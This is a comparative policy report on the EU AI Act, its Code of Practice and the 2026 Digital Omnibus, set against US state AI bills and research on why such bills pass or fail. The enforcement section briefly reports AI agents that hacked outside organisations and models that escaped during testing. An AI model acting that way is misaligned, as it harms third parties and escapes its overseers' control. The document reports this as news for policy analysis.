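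Some high-risk systems stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. A European Commission document from late 2025 lists the main requirements for high-risk systems as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

The firm that sells the applicant-scoring tool from the earlier example would have to meet these requirements before putting the tool on the market. It would have to look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The retail chain would have less to do. Only certain deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They are mainly public bodies, companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that score customers,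 so the chain would be exempt. Colorado's original act would have required the chain to complete an impact assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out basic duties for every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models can skip the documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

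Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It is broader than catastrophic risk in the American frontier laws. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a smaller model in the tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This power partly addresses Gavin Newsom's objection to the size threshold in SB 1047.

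A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can then contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk.

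### The four duties and the Code of Practice

The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
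- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that these duties are broadly worded. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

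*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the code's measures one by one. A company that signs must write a safety framework that divides risks into tiers and defines which are acceptable. For each model, it must identify possible harms, work out how they could happen, test the model, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

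If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, a company that had signed the code would have to compare the danger with its own criteria before release. This requirement is close to the release ban that Kathy Hochul removed from New York's RAISE Act, but the European code lets the developer define what is unacceptable. As one safeguard against weak criteria, the company must give the regulator an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it.

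The code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Europe's list of incidents is longer than California's, but California's deadline is shorter when lives are at imminent risk.

### Regulators and fines

The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the other rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models and restrict their access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). No official in California, New York or Illinois has either power under those states' frontier laws.

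The European Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission's *Article 101* allows these fines when a developer breaks the rules, gives misleading answers to the Commission's questions, or refuses access to a model. Companies that use AI for a banned purpose face the highest fines, up to 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

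### Two developers compared

Suppose two American companies each release a model in Europe, California, New York and Illinois. The smaller has $200 million in annual revenue and trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The larger has $600 million and used 2 × 10^26. Both must follow the AI Act, which applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

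| Law | Smaller company's duties | Larger company's duties | Larger company's maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties, notice to the Commission and all four systemic-risk duties | The same | About $18 million |
| California SB 53 | None | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Similar to California's, from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |
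| Illinois SB 315 | None | Model and incident reports from January 2027; framework and annual audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The smaller company is at three times the European threshold but less than a third of the American one. In the United States it would have no safety duties under the frontier laws, though California's AB 2013 would require a summary of its training data. In Europe it would have to test its model for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. Its maximum fine would also be relatively heavy, because €15 million is far more than 3 per cent of its revenue.

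The four European duties apply regardless of a company's revenue. If the smaller company used 2 × 10^26 operations for its next model, the states would require only basic information about the model and reports of critical incidents, but its European duties would stay the same.

Europe's heavier tier appears to cover several times as many models as the state laws do. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The list is based on estimates and probably misses some models.

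The larger company could not simply reuse its European paperwork in the United States. The AI Act keeps what developers give the Commission under Article 55 confidential, but the state laws require them to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Illinois also requires an annual compliance audit. The AI Act does not require outside evaluation, and the code lets a company skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

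### Why a general law passed in Europe

In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose legislation, and its proposals cover the whole market. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Member state governments agreed on their position in December 2022, the European Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023, according to the chronology in European Sources Online. They signed the act on 13 June 2024. Negotiators thus had more than three years to work on a single text, while a bill in an American state would have expired at least once in that time.

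No single politician could have stopped the act the way governors stopped bills in Virginia and California. It needed a majority in Parliament and a large majority of national governments, so a government that disliked the act had to find allies to block it.

The EU's power to pass the act comes mainly from Article 114 of its treaty, which allows common rules to keep the internal market working. iTeh Standards' *2024/1689*, a catalogue summary of the act, gives preventing market fragmentation as one purpose of its uniform duties. The patchwork argument therefore favoured a general AI law in Europe, since companies that feared 27 national laws had a reason to accept a single European one. Companies had no such reason to accept Virginia's HB 2094, which would have added to other states' rules without replacing any.

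The Commission also had a model in European product-safety law. For products such as toys and lifts, legislators set general safety requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. A manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act uses the same method, so legislators could cover many industries without first agreeing how to test each kind of system. Colorado's legislators had no such framework to build on and relied on a broad duty of reasonable care.

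The EU's institutional structure made a general law easier to pass, but it did not determine how strict that law would be.

### Resistance during the negotiations

The original proposal focused on uses of AI, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to CSIS, negotiators for the member states were reluctant from the start to impose obligations on frontier model developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The final act puts four short duties in law and leaves the details to a voluntary code.

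CSIS also reports that European legislators never considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on companies that rent out computing power, both of which California's SB 1047 included. Experts told the think tank that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the comparison, advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she knows the institution well but is not a detached observer of its work. Still, the texts support her on this point, since the bill California's legislature passed was stricter on frontier models than the AI Act.

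The dispute resumed when experts and companies drafted the code. Industry complained that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions to outside evaluation left companies considerable discretion.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Late in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that legislators separated the AI changes from the rest of the package and rushed them through to beat the August deadline. The new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026.

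According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking systems. Companies could not easily follow unfinished standards. Both delays came from the product-safety method that had made the act easier to pass.

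The omnibus also permanently reduced some duties. The original act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but companies now have to support that understanding instead. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only assist users or improve performance, and extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. They wrote that the changes would not lower the level of protection. That claim is hard to accept for the delay, because someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in early 2027 will have none of the protections that the high-risk rules were meant to provide by then.

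The omnibus made the act stricter in one area. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Texas's HB 149 does not cover such general generators because of its "sole intent" test.

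The EU and Colorado both postponed their rules on high-risk AI systems shortly before the rules were due to take effect, after complaints about the burden on companies. Colorado later repealed its main duties, whereas the EU has kept most of its requirements and set new dates for them. Neither had high-risk duties in force at the end of 2025.

### Enforcement so far

The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce those duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their four additional duties.

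Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links the EU's requests for information from AI developers to the summer's security incidents at AI laboratories. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. California had concluded that the same hack did not meet its reporting threshold.

In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use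 of their models.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents, because the models were being tested when they escaped. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development". The two provisions could be consistent if the duties begin when a developer releases a model but then also cover how it was built. On that reading, the act would not cover a model that escaped and was never released. Europe would then have a gap much like California's, though California's comes from its narrow definition of a reportable incident.

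In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

Enforcement of the bans has been slower. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action a year after the bans took effect, and that responsibility was divided among many national bodies. In a 2026 review, the European Commission said that member states were still designating those bodies.

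*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers. He is right about the delays to the high-risk rules. His point about enforcement is less certain, because the AI Office used its new powers within weeks and has pressed two of the largest American developers for answers. A fine or a restriction on a model would be much stronger evidence that the office can enforce the act.

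### Whether the states copied Europe

Critics of state AI bills often describe them as European regulation brought to America. The description fits some bills on high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins traced the first draft of Texas's bill partly to the AI Act, and that draft included a general ban on social scoring, as the Act does. Colorado's original law shared the terms "high-risk" and "deployer" with the Act. Its sponsors introduced it in April 2024, a month after the European Parliament approved the Act's final text, so they could have borrowed from it.

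Colorado's legislators seem to have taken their categories partly from Europe but their central legal duty mainly from American law. The state imposed a duty of reasonable care, whereas the EU requires high-risk systems to meet a set of product requirements. Colorado's exemption for efforts to increase diversity also came from an American debate.

CSIS concludes that the American and European texts on frontier AI developed together between late 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved, and rejects the idea that Europe exported its model for these laws. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then worked on the European code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the California expert report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic, and many of the same campaign groups took part.

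The content of the laws fits this account. The states took their computing threshold from President Biden's executive order, which predates the deal on the AI Act. California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents have no direct European counterpart, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues cited by Schwab and colleagues. A legislature copying Europe would also be very unlikely to have written SB 1047.

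CSIS compared only frontier bills, so its finding does not show where the high-risk bills came from. Shared development is also compatible with some European influence, since people who worked on both texts could have taken ideas from either one to the other.

Europe's law might influence American developers even if no state copied it. Schwab and colleagues present two views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe, so Americans gain little. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and adapting a model for each market is expensive, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it. Each view can be true of different duties. A safeguard trained into a model would probably protect users in Ohio too, but they would learn nothing from a risk report that a company sends to Brussels.

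Few other governments have followed Europe. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

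## What the cases share, and which explanations fit

The table compares twelve bills from nine states, roughly in the order a governor or legislature decided them. It leaves out bills still pending, such as those in Massachusetts and Michigan. The entries on reach are estimates. Only a few companies train models above the frontier threshold, while a high-risk bill covers employers, lenders, landlords and insurers that use scoring software, of which there are probably thousands in each state.

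| Bill | Main duty | Companies reached | Governor | AI industry | Federal threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Rules for high-risk systems | Thousands | Threatened veto | Unclear | None | Died in House |
| Colorado SB 205 (2024) | Reasonable care against discrimination | Thousands | Signed with reservations | Trade groups opposed | None at signing; lawsuit before repeal | Enacted, never enforced, replaced |
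| California SB 1047 (2024) | Reasonable care; no release of unreasonably dangerous models | A handful | Vetoed | OpenAI, Google and Meta critical; Anthropic mildly in favour | None | Vetoed |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Reasonable care against discrimination | Thousands | Vetoed | Mostly opposed | None | Vetoed |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Mainly transparency | Thousands | Threatened veto | Unclear | Moratorium before Congress | Died in House |
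| Texas HB 1709, later HB 149 (2025) | Reasonable care, cut to bans on intentional misuse | Thousands | Signed final version | Lobbied against first draft | None when sponsor cut it; moratorium before Congress at signing | Enacted without the duty |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety framework and incident reports | A handful | Signed | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI opposed | Moratorium defeated; funding threat proposed | Enacted without audits |
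| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Release ban, cut to safety framework and incident reports | A handful | Rewrote, then signed | Wanted California's text | Executive order eight days earlier | Enacted without the ban |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Safety and child protection plans | A handful | Mixed | Unclear | White House memo | Set aside in House |
| Florida SB 482 (2026) | Child safety on companion chatbots; disclosure | Chatbot operators | Proposed it | Trade group opposed | White House calls | Died in House twice |
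| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Notices in hiring; internal risk reports at frontier developers | Thousands for notices | Signed | Trade group sought veto | Funding threat | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety framework and annual audit | A handful | Supported | OpenAI in favour; TechNet critical | Funding threat | Enacted |

### Strict duties failed at either scale

Six texts contained a duty of care, a ban on releasing dangerous models or a full set of rules for high-risk AI: Connecticut's 2024 bill, Colorado's act, SB 1047, Virginia's bill, the first Texas draft and the RAISE Act as legislators passed it in June 2025. No state has enforced any of them. Two covered a handful of developers, and the other four covered companies in many industries.

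Nine texts had lighter requirements, and six of them became law: SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, SB 315, Texas's HB 149, Connecticut's SB 5 and Colorado's 2026 replacement. The Utah and Florida bills failed, as did Connecticut's 2025 bill. In its narrower comparison of frontier bills, CSIS also found that the versions with the heaviest requirements failed, while those that mirrored industry practice passed.

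These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because several of the lighter laws began as strict bills and were then amended, so they are not independent cases, and because well-known bills are not a random sample. Still, a bill's strictness predicts its outcome better than the number of companies it covered does.

Ordinary attrition cannot account for this pattern, since the failure of every high-risk bill in 2025 would have been unlikely at normal passage rates.

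### Governors

Three governors each resisted a strict text and accepted a milder one. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Kathy Hochul would not accept the June text of the RAISE Act as it stood, and signed it only once legislators had agreed to replace it. Ned Lamont blocked SB 2 and signed SB 5. The governor, the ruling party and the main sponsor stayed the same in each state, so none of them can explain why the outcome changed. Lamont fits this pattern least well, because he also blocked the 2025 version of SB 2 after its sponsor had removed the most controversial sections.

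Governors were therefore decisive for the bills that came close to passing, but mattered less for the rest. Most of the high-risk bills in 2025 never moved past introduction, so no governor had to take a position on them. Some committees may have dropped bills because they expected a veto, though this would be hard to document. A governor's support was not enough either. The Florida House refused to take up Ron DeSantis's bill even though his own party controlled the chamber.

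A governor's veto also needs its own explanation. Newsom, Youngkin, Lamont and Polis drew most of their reasons from arguments that businesses were making.

### Industry opposition and lost investment

Some part of the technology industry opposed nearly every bill in the table, including most of those that passed, so opposition alone does not show which bills will fail. It is much more useful for explaining what legislators removed. California dropped audits from SB 53, Texas dropped its duty of care, and New York dropped its release ban, each after companies or their trade groups pressed for lighter requirements. Illinois kept its audit requirement in a bill that the largest developer to take a public position supported.

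Denford and colleagues studied 386 bills and found that AI bills tended not to pass in high-income states with Democratic-leaning voters. They speculate that powerful technology companies in those states persuade legislators to stall, but lobbying was not among the six conditions they examined. They also found fewer failed bills in states with strong business environments, and suggest that companies there help improve the drafting. Each explanation could be true of some bills.

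Youngkin, a Republican, feared losing investment, as did the Democrats Lamont and Polis. The size of a state's AI industry does not seem to have determined how strong that fear was. California passed the first frontier law even though 32 of the top 50 AI companies are based there, according to Built In, a technology news site.

The fear may be stronger in states that are trying to attract an industry than in the state that already has it. California's companies have employees, investors and universities nearby, which makes a threat to leave less believable. A governor of Virginia or Connecticut is competing for companies that have not yet arrived. This explanation would fit the cases, but two governors' statements are weak evidence for a general rule.

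### Federal preemption

House Republicans proposed the moratorium in May 2025, so it cannot have caused Newsom's veto in September 2024, Youngkin's in March 2025, the failure of Connecticut's 2024 bill or the cuts to the Texas bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though, as CSIS notes, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended two months earlier limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules.

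Brennen and colleagues argue that the moratorium had the opposite effect in some Democratic-led states, where it appears to have "kick-started" strong AI bills, including the RAISE Act. But Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, two months before the moratorium was proposed. The debate in Congress may still have helped him win votes in June.

The federal government could also have influenced states without threatening to override their laws. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes partly explains why states moved away from bills on algorithmic discrimination. This is plausible for Texas and Virginia in early 2025, but it cannot explain Polis's objections to Colorado's act in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

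In 2026 the threat to broadband money did not stop Connecticut or Illinois, while the Utah and Florida bills failed. The White House probably had more influence over legislators from the president's party, but Utah and Florida differ from Illinois in many other ways that could also explain the outcomes.

### Why bills covering thousands of companies fared worse

Frontier bills lost their strictest provisions but kept some safety duties, while high-risk bills usually lost all their safety duties. Colorado's replacement law and Texas's HB 149 no longer require a company to look for discrimination.

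A standard argument in political science, associated with the economist Mancur Olson, would predict the opposite. A few large companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than thousands that each face a modest cost, so they should be better at defeating a bill. But employers and lenders did not have to organise from nothing, because chambers of commerce and trade associations already represented them.

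The work needed to comply also differed. Leading developers were already writing safety frameworks when California made them compulsory, so a frontier law could impose a real duty without adding much work. A retail chain using a tool to score applicants would have had to create its risk programme and impact assessments from scratch.

Frontier laws also spare small companies. A revenue threshold of $500 million exempts start-ups, which removes Youngkin's most specific objection, one Lamont had also raised for years. A high-risk bill can exempt small firms too, as Colorado's partly did, but each exemption leaves more job applicants unprotected, and a small landlord's screening software can reject someone just as unfairly as a large one's.

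The location of the affected companies also matters. Most of the cost of a frontier law in Illinois falls on companies headquartered in California. A high-risk law affects employers in every legislator's district, and those employers can call their representative.

Finally, frontier developers disagreed. Anthropic supported SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it, so Newsom could sign the bill with a major AI company's support. Virginia's bill won over a few telecommunications companies, but most of the technology industry stayed opposed.

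### Unclear definitions and thin evidence

Broad AI bills are hard to draft. ACLU (2026) applied computational methods to 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025. One method draws an arrow from each defined term to every other term its definition uses. A loop means the bill defines a term partly in terms of itself. For example, a bill might define a "high-risk system" as one that makes a "consequential decision", and a consequential decision as one made by a high-risk system. The method also shows which terms many other definitions depend on, since an error in one of those affects much of the bill. Gluck and colleagues likewise list uncertainty over definitions among the problems that states had not solved by late 2025.

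Vague terms gave opponents a good argument in Colorado and Virginia, but they did not make failure inevitable, since rules or amendments could have clarified them. Drafting problems therefore explain delay better than they explain defeat. Frontier bills were easier to define precisely because they could use a numerical computing threshold.

Frontier bills did better than discrimination bills despite having less evidence of harm behind them, so thin evidence was probably not the main obstacle. People had already brought lawsuits over biased hiring software, while no AI model had caused a catastrophe of the size the frontier laws describe. Evidence did affect what the frontier bills required, since Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly for lacking an empirical basis and then signed a law designed to produce more information.

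Legislators may also have heard more about AI's benefits than its risks. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. The reports covered the benefits in more depth than the risks, which they often described briefly and vaguely. This could help explain why so few legislators proposed broad safety bills. It does little to explain why the bills in the table failed, since their sponsors knew the risks well.

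### What statistical studies found

The most detailed study of which states adopt AI laws, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), covers an earlier period. It used a list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states had enacted 27. For each state and year, the study recorded whether the state adopted its first AI law, then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of adoption varied with 15 state characteristics. A second version of the analysis also counted later laws.

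| Factor | Association with adopting an AI law |
|---|---|
| Unemployment one percentage point higher | Odds about 60 to 65 per cent lower |
| Democrats control legislature and governor's office | Odds about six to nine times higher, but weak statistical evidence |
| Larger share of the US economy | Odds higher, weak statistical evidence |
| Governor's party | No reliable association |
| Professional legislature | No reliable association |
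| Neighbouring state has an AI law | No reliable association |

The odds in this table are converted from the coefficients Parinandi and colleagues report. The estimate for Democratic control looks large, but its margin of error includes no effect. The unemployment result is firmer. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that when jobs are scarce, legislators avoid a technology voters associate with job losses. However, the period included the pandemic, which disrupted both employment and legislatures.

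They also examined how individual legislators voted. On bills meant to protect consumers, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely to vote yes, with the predicted probability falling from 99.8 to 84 per cent. Most Republican votes were still in favour, partly because leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill they expect to lose. On other AI bills, the parties did not differ reliably.

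These results are only indirect evidence about safety duties. The 27 laws included study committees and economic development programmes, and none resembled Colorado's act or SB 53. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT's release.

Newer studies cover more bills but report less about the size of the effects. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes preliminary results from 1,116 AI bills introduced between 2020 and 2025, of which 175 became law. It finds that a state is more likely to enact AI laws if its neighbours have done so. Parinandi and colleagues did not find this effect, possibly because they had only 27 laws to study. For frontier laws, though, geography seems unimportant, since California, New York and Illinois share no borders.

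In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of conditions associated with states introducing AI bills, not the separate effect of each condition. Younger states with Democratic-leaning voters introduced many bills, as did high-income states with Democratic governors. They later found that bills often stall in rich Democratic-leaning states. Together, these findings suggest that the states most interested in regulating AI also have the most trouble passing bills. But the data end in October 2025, when many of those states' bills were still pending.

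### Legislative capacity and party control

All three frontier laws came from states with large, well-staffed legislatures that meet for much of the year, which fits the idea that regulating AI takes expertise and time. But Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in about six weeks, and Texas passed HB 149 even though its legislature meets only every other year. Parinandi and colleagues' result for professional legislatures also doesn't support the idea. Short sessions may harm a law's quality more than its chances of passing. Colorado passed its act within a month of its introduction and spent the next two years trying to rewrite it.

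Legislative sessions also limit how quickly states can copy each other. The UC Davis researchers found that the median AI law took 10 months to enact. At that pace, a legislator who introduced a copy of SB 53 the week Newsom signed it could have expected it to become law in about July 2026, when Illinois enacted SB 315.

Republican-led states were generally willing to pass AI laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that 62 per cent of the 219 AI bills signed by August 2025 came from states Donald Trump won in 2024. He won 31 of the 50 states, also 62 per cent, so the states he won and the states he lost passed about the same number on average. Gluck and colleagues report that Democrats introduced more than 75 per cent of the AI bills they studied, while Republicans introduced nearly 41 per cent of those signed into law. A Republican's bill was therefore about twice as likely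 to pass as a Democrat's. Many of those bills dealt with government use of AI or protected companies from liability.

Every state that had enacted a cross-sector law with safety duties by the end of 2025 had a Democratic governor and legislature. Democratic control therefore looks close to a requirement, but it is far from sufficient, since 12 of the 15 states that Democrats fully controlled that year had no such law.

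The split between the parties may be recent. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found broad support for AI regulation in both parties. They also studied how four AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that agreement weakened as lobbying became better organised and proposals went from mild to stronger measures. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted responded, and they studied no failed bills. But their account matches the later cases, in which Republicans voted for transparency in Illinois and Connecticut but against a duty of care in Virginia.

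### Public opinion

Weak public support cannot explain why so few states imposed these duties. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of adults, including 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent of adults preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey did not ask which rules people had in mind.

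The size of the majority depends on the alternative that pollsters offer. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81 per cent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred regulatory guardrails and 6 per cent preferred no regulation. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and few people choose "no regulation" of anything risky. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* offered a more attractive alternative, minimal regulation to promote innovation, but 59 per cent still preferred strict regulation and 25 per cent chose the alternative.

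People also support specific duties that states have rejected or weakened. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 89 per cent of respondents supported making companies publish safety-test results. The same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, which no state requires. Of those surveyed, 43 per cent thought that rules drafted by the industry mainly benefited companies, and 9 per cent thought they mainly protected the public.

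But few voters choose candidates because of AI. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other issue in the previous year. A poll for the online magazine The Argument found that a quarter of voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. So a governor could veto a popular AI bill at little risk, especially when the companies that opposed it were paying close attention.

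People who support AI rules also may not want states to write them. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of respondents said the federal government should take the lead, 15 per cent chose the states, and 33 per cent were unsure. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest from an advocacy group, reports that voters trust states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one. The results may differ because the questions were different, as someone can want Congress to lead and still trust it less than their own legislature.

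Most people do not want Congress to stop states from regulating AI while it decides what to do. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, half of likely voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, 20 per cent would let them act indefinitely, and 16 per cent would bar them from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found in late 2025 that 57 per cent opposed adding preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill and 19 per cent supported it.

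### Why privacy laws spread

Comprehensive privacy laws show that states can regulate thousands of companies across industries. California passed the first in June 2018, Virginia passed the second in March 2021, and by the end of 2024 about 20 states had one. Brennen and colleagues contrast this success with the failure of the algorithmic discrimination bills in 2025.

The two kinds of bill had much in common, including some sponsors, text shared between states and enforcement by the attorney general. The main difference was that technology companies accepted the privacy laws and helped to shape many of them. Those laws let people see their data, delete it or refuse some uses of it. Many companies had already built privacy systems to comply with European and Californian law, so another similar statute added less work.

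Privacy law therefore weakens the argument that AI bills failed because they covered too many companies. A broad law can spread from state to state when the industry finds its terms tolerable. Connecticut's SB 1295, the privacy amendment that passed while SB 2 failed, supports this.

AI regulation was also still young at the end of 2025. Colorado had signed its AI Act only 19 months earlier. At the same point after California's privacy law, no other state had passed a comparable one either, so a shortage of followers was normal at that stage. California's voters later strengthened their privacy law, in 2020, whereas Colorado's legislature replaced its AI Act with a weaker one. States have since slowed in passing privacy laws too, and none passed a new comprehensive one in 2025.

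One large state's law can make other states' laws unnecessary only if it also benefits people in those states. SB 53 does, but privacy and high-risk AI laws mostly do not. SB 53 came too late to explain why so few states had cross-sector safety duties by the end of 2025, and New York and Illinois passed their own versions anyway.

### What so few cases cannot separate

SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in several ways that might explain why Newsom signed it. It was milder, but it also had Anthropic's full support, followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, and came a year later, when models were more capable. No one can tell which of these differences mattered most to him, and he might have signed a somewhat stricter bill in 2025.

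The high-risk bills raise a similar problem because they covered thousands of companies, imposed unfamiliar duties and concerned discrimination, on which the parties increasingly disagreed. No state considered a bill that placed strict new duties on thousands of companies for a less divisive purpose, so the cases cannot show how much the subject of discrimination affected the outcomes.

In Utah and Florida, Republican leaders blocked bills that the White House also opposed. A Republican House speaker who dislikes regulation may stop a bill without any pressure from Washington, and this may have happened in Florida.

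Massachusetts may soon provide a more useful case, because OpenAI and Google oppose its Senate's plan for outside evaluations of frontier models. If Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, signs those rules unchanged, a strict duty will become law despite opposition from two of the largest developers. If the rules fail, the result will be harder to interpret, because the economic package that contains them could fail for unrelated reasons.
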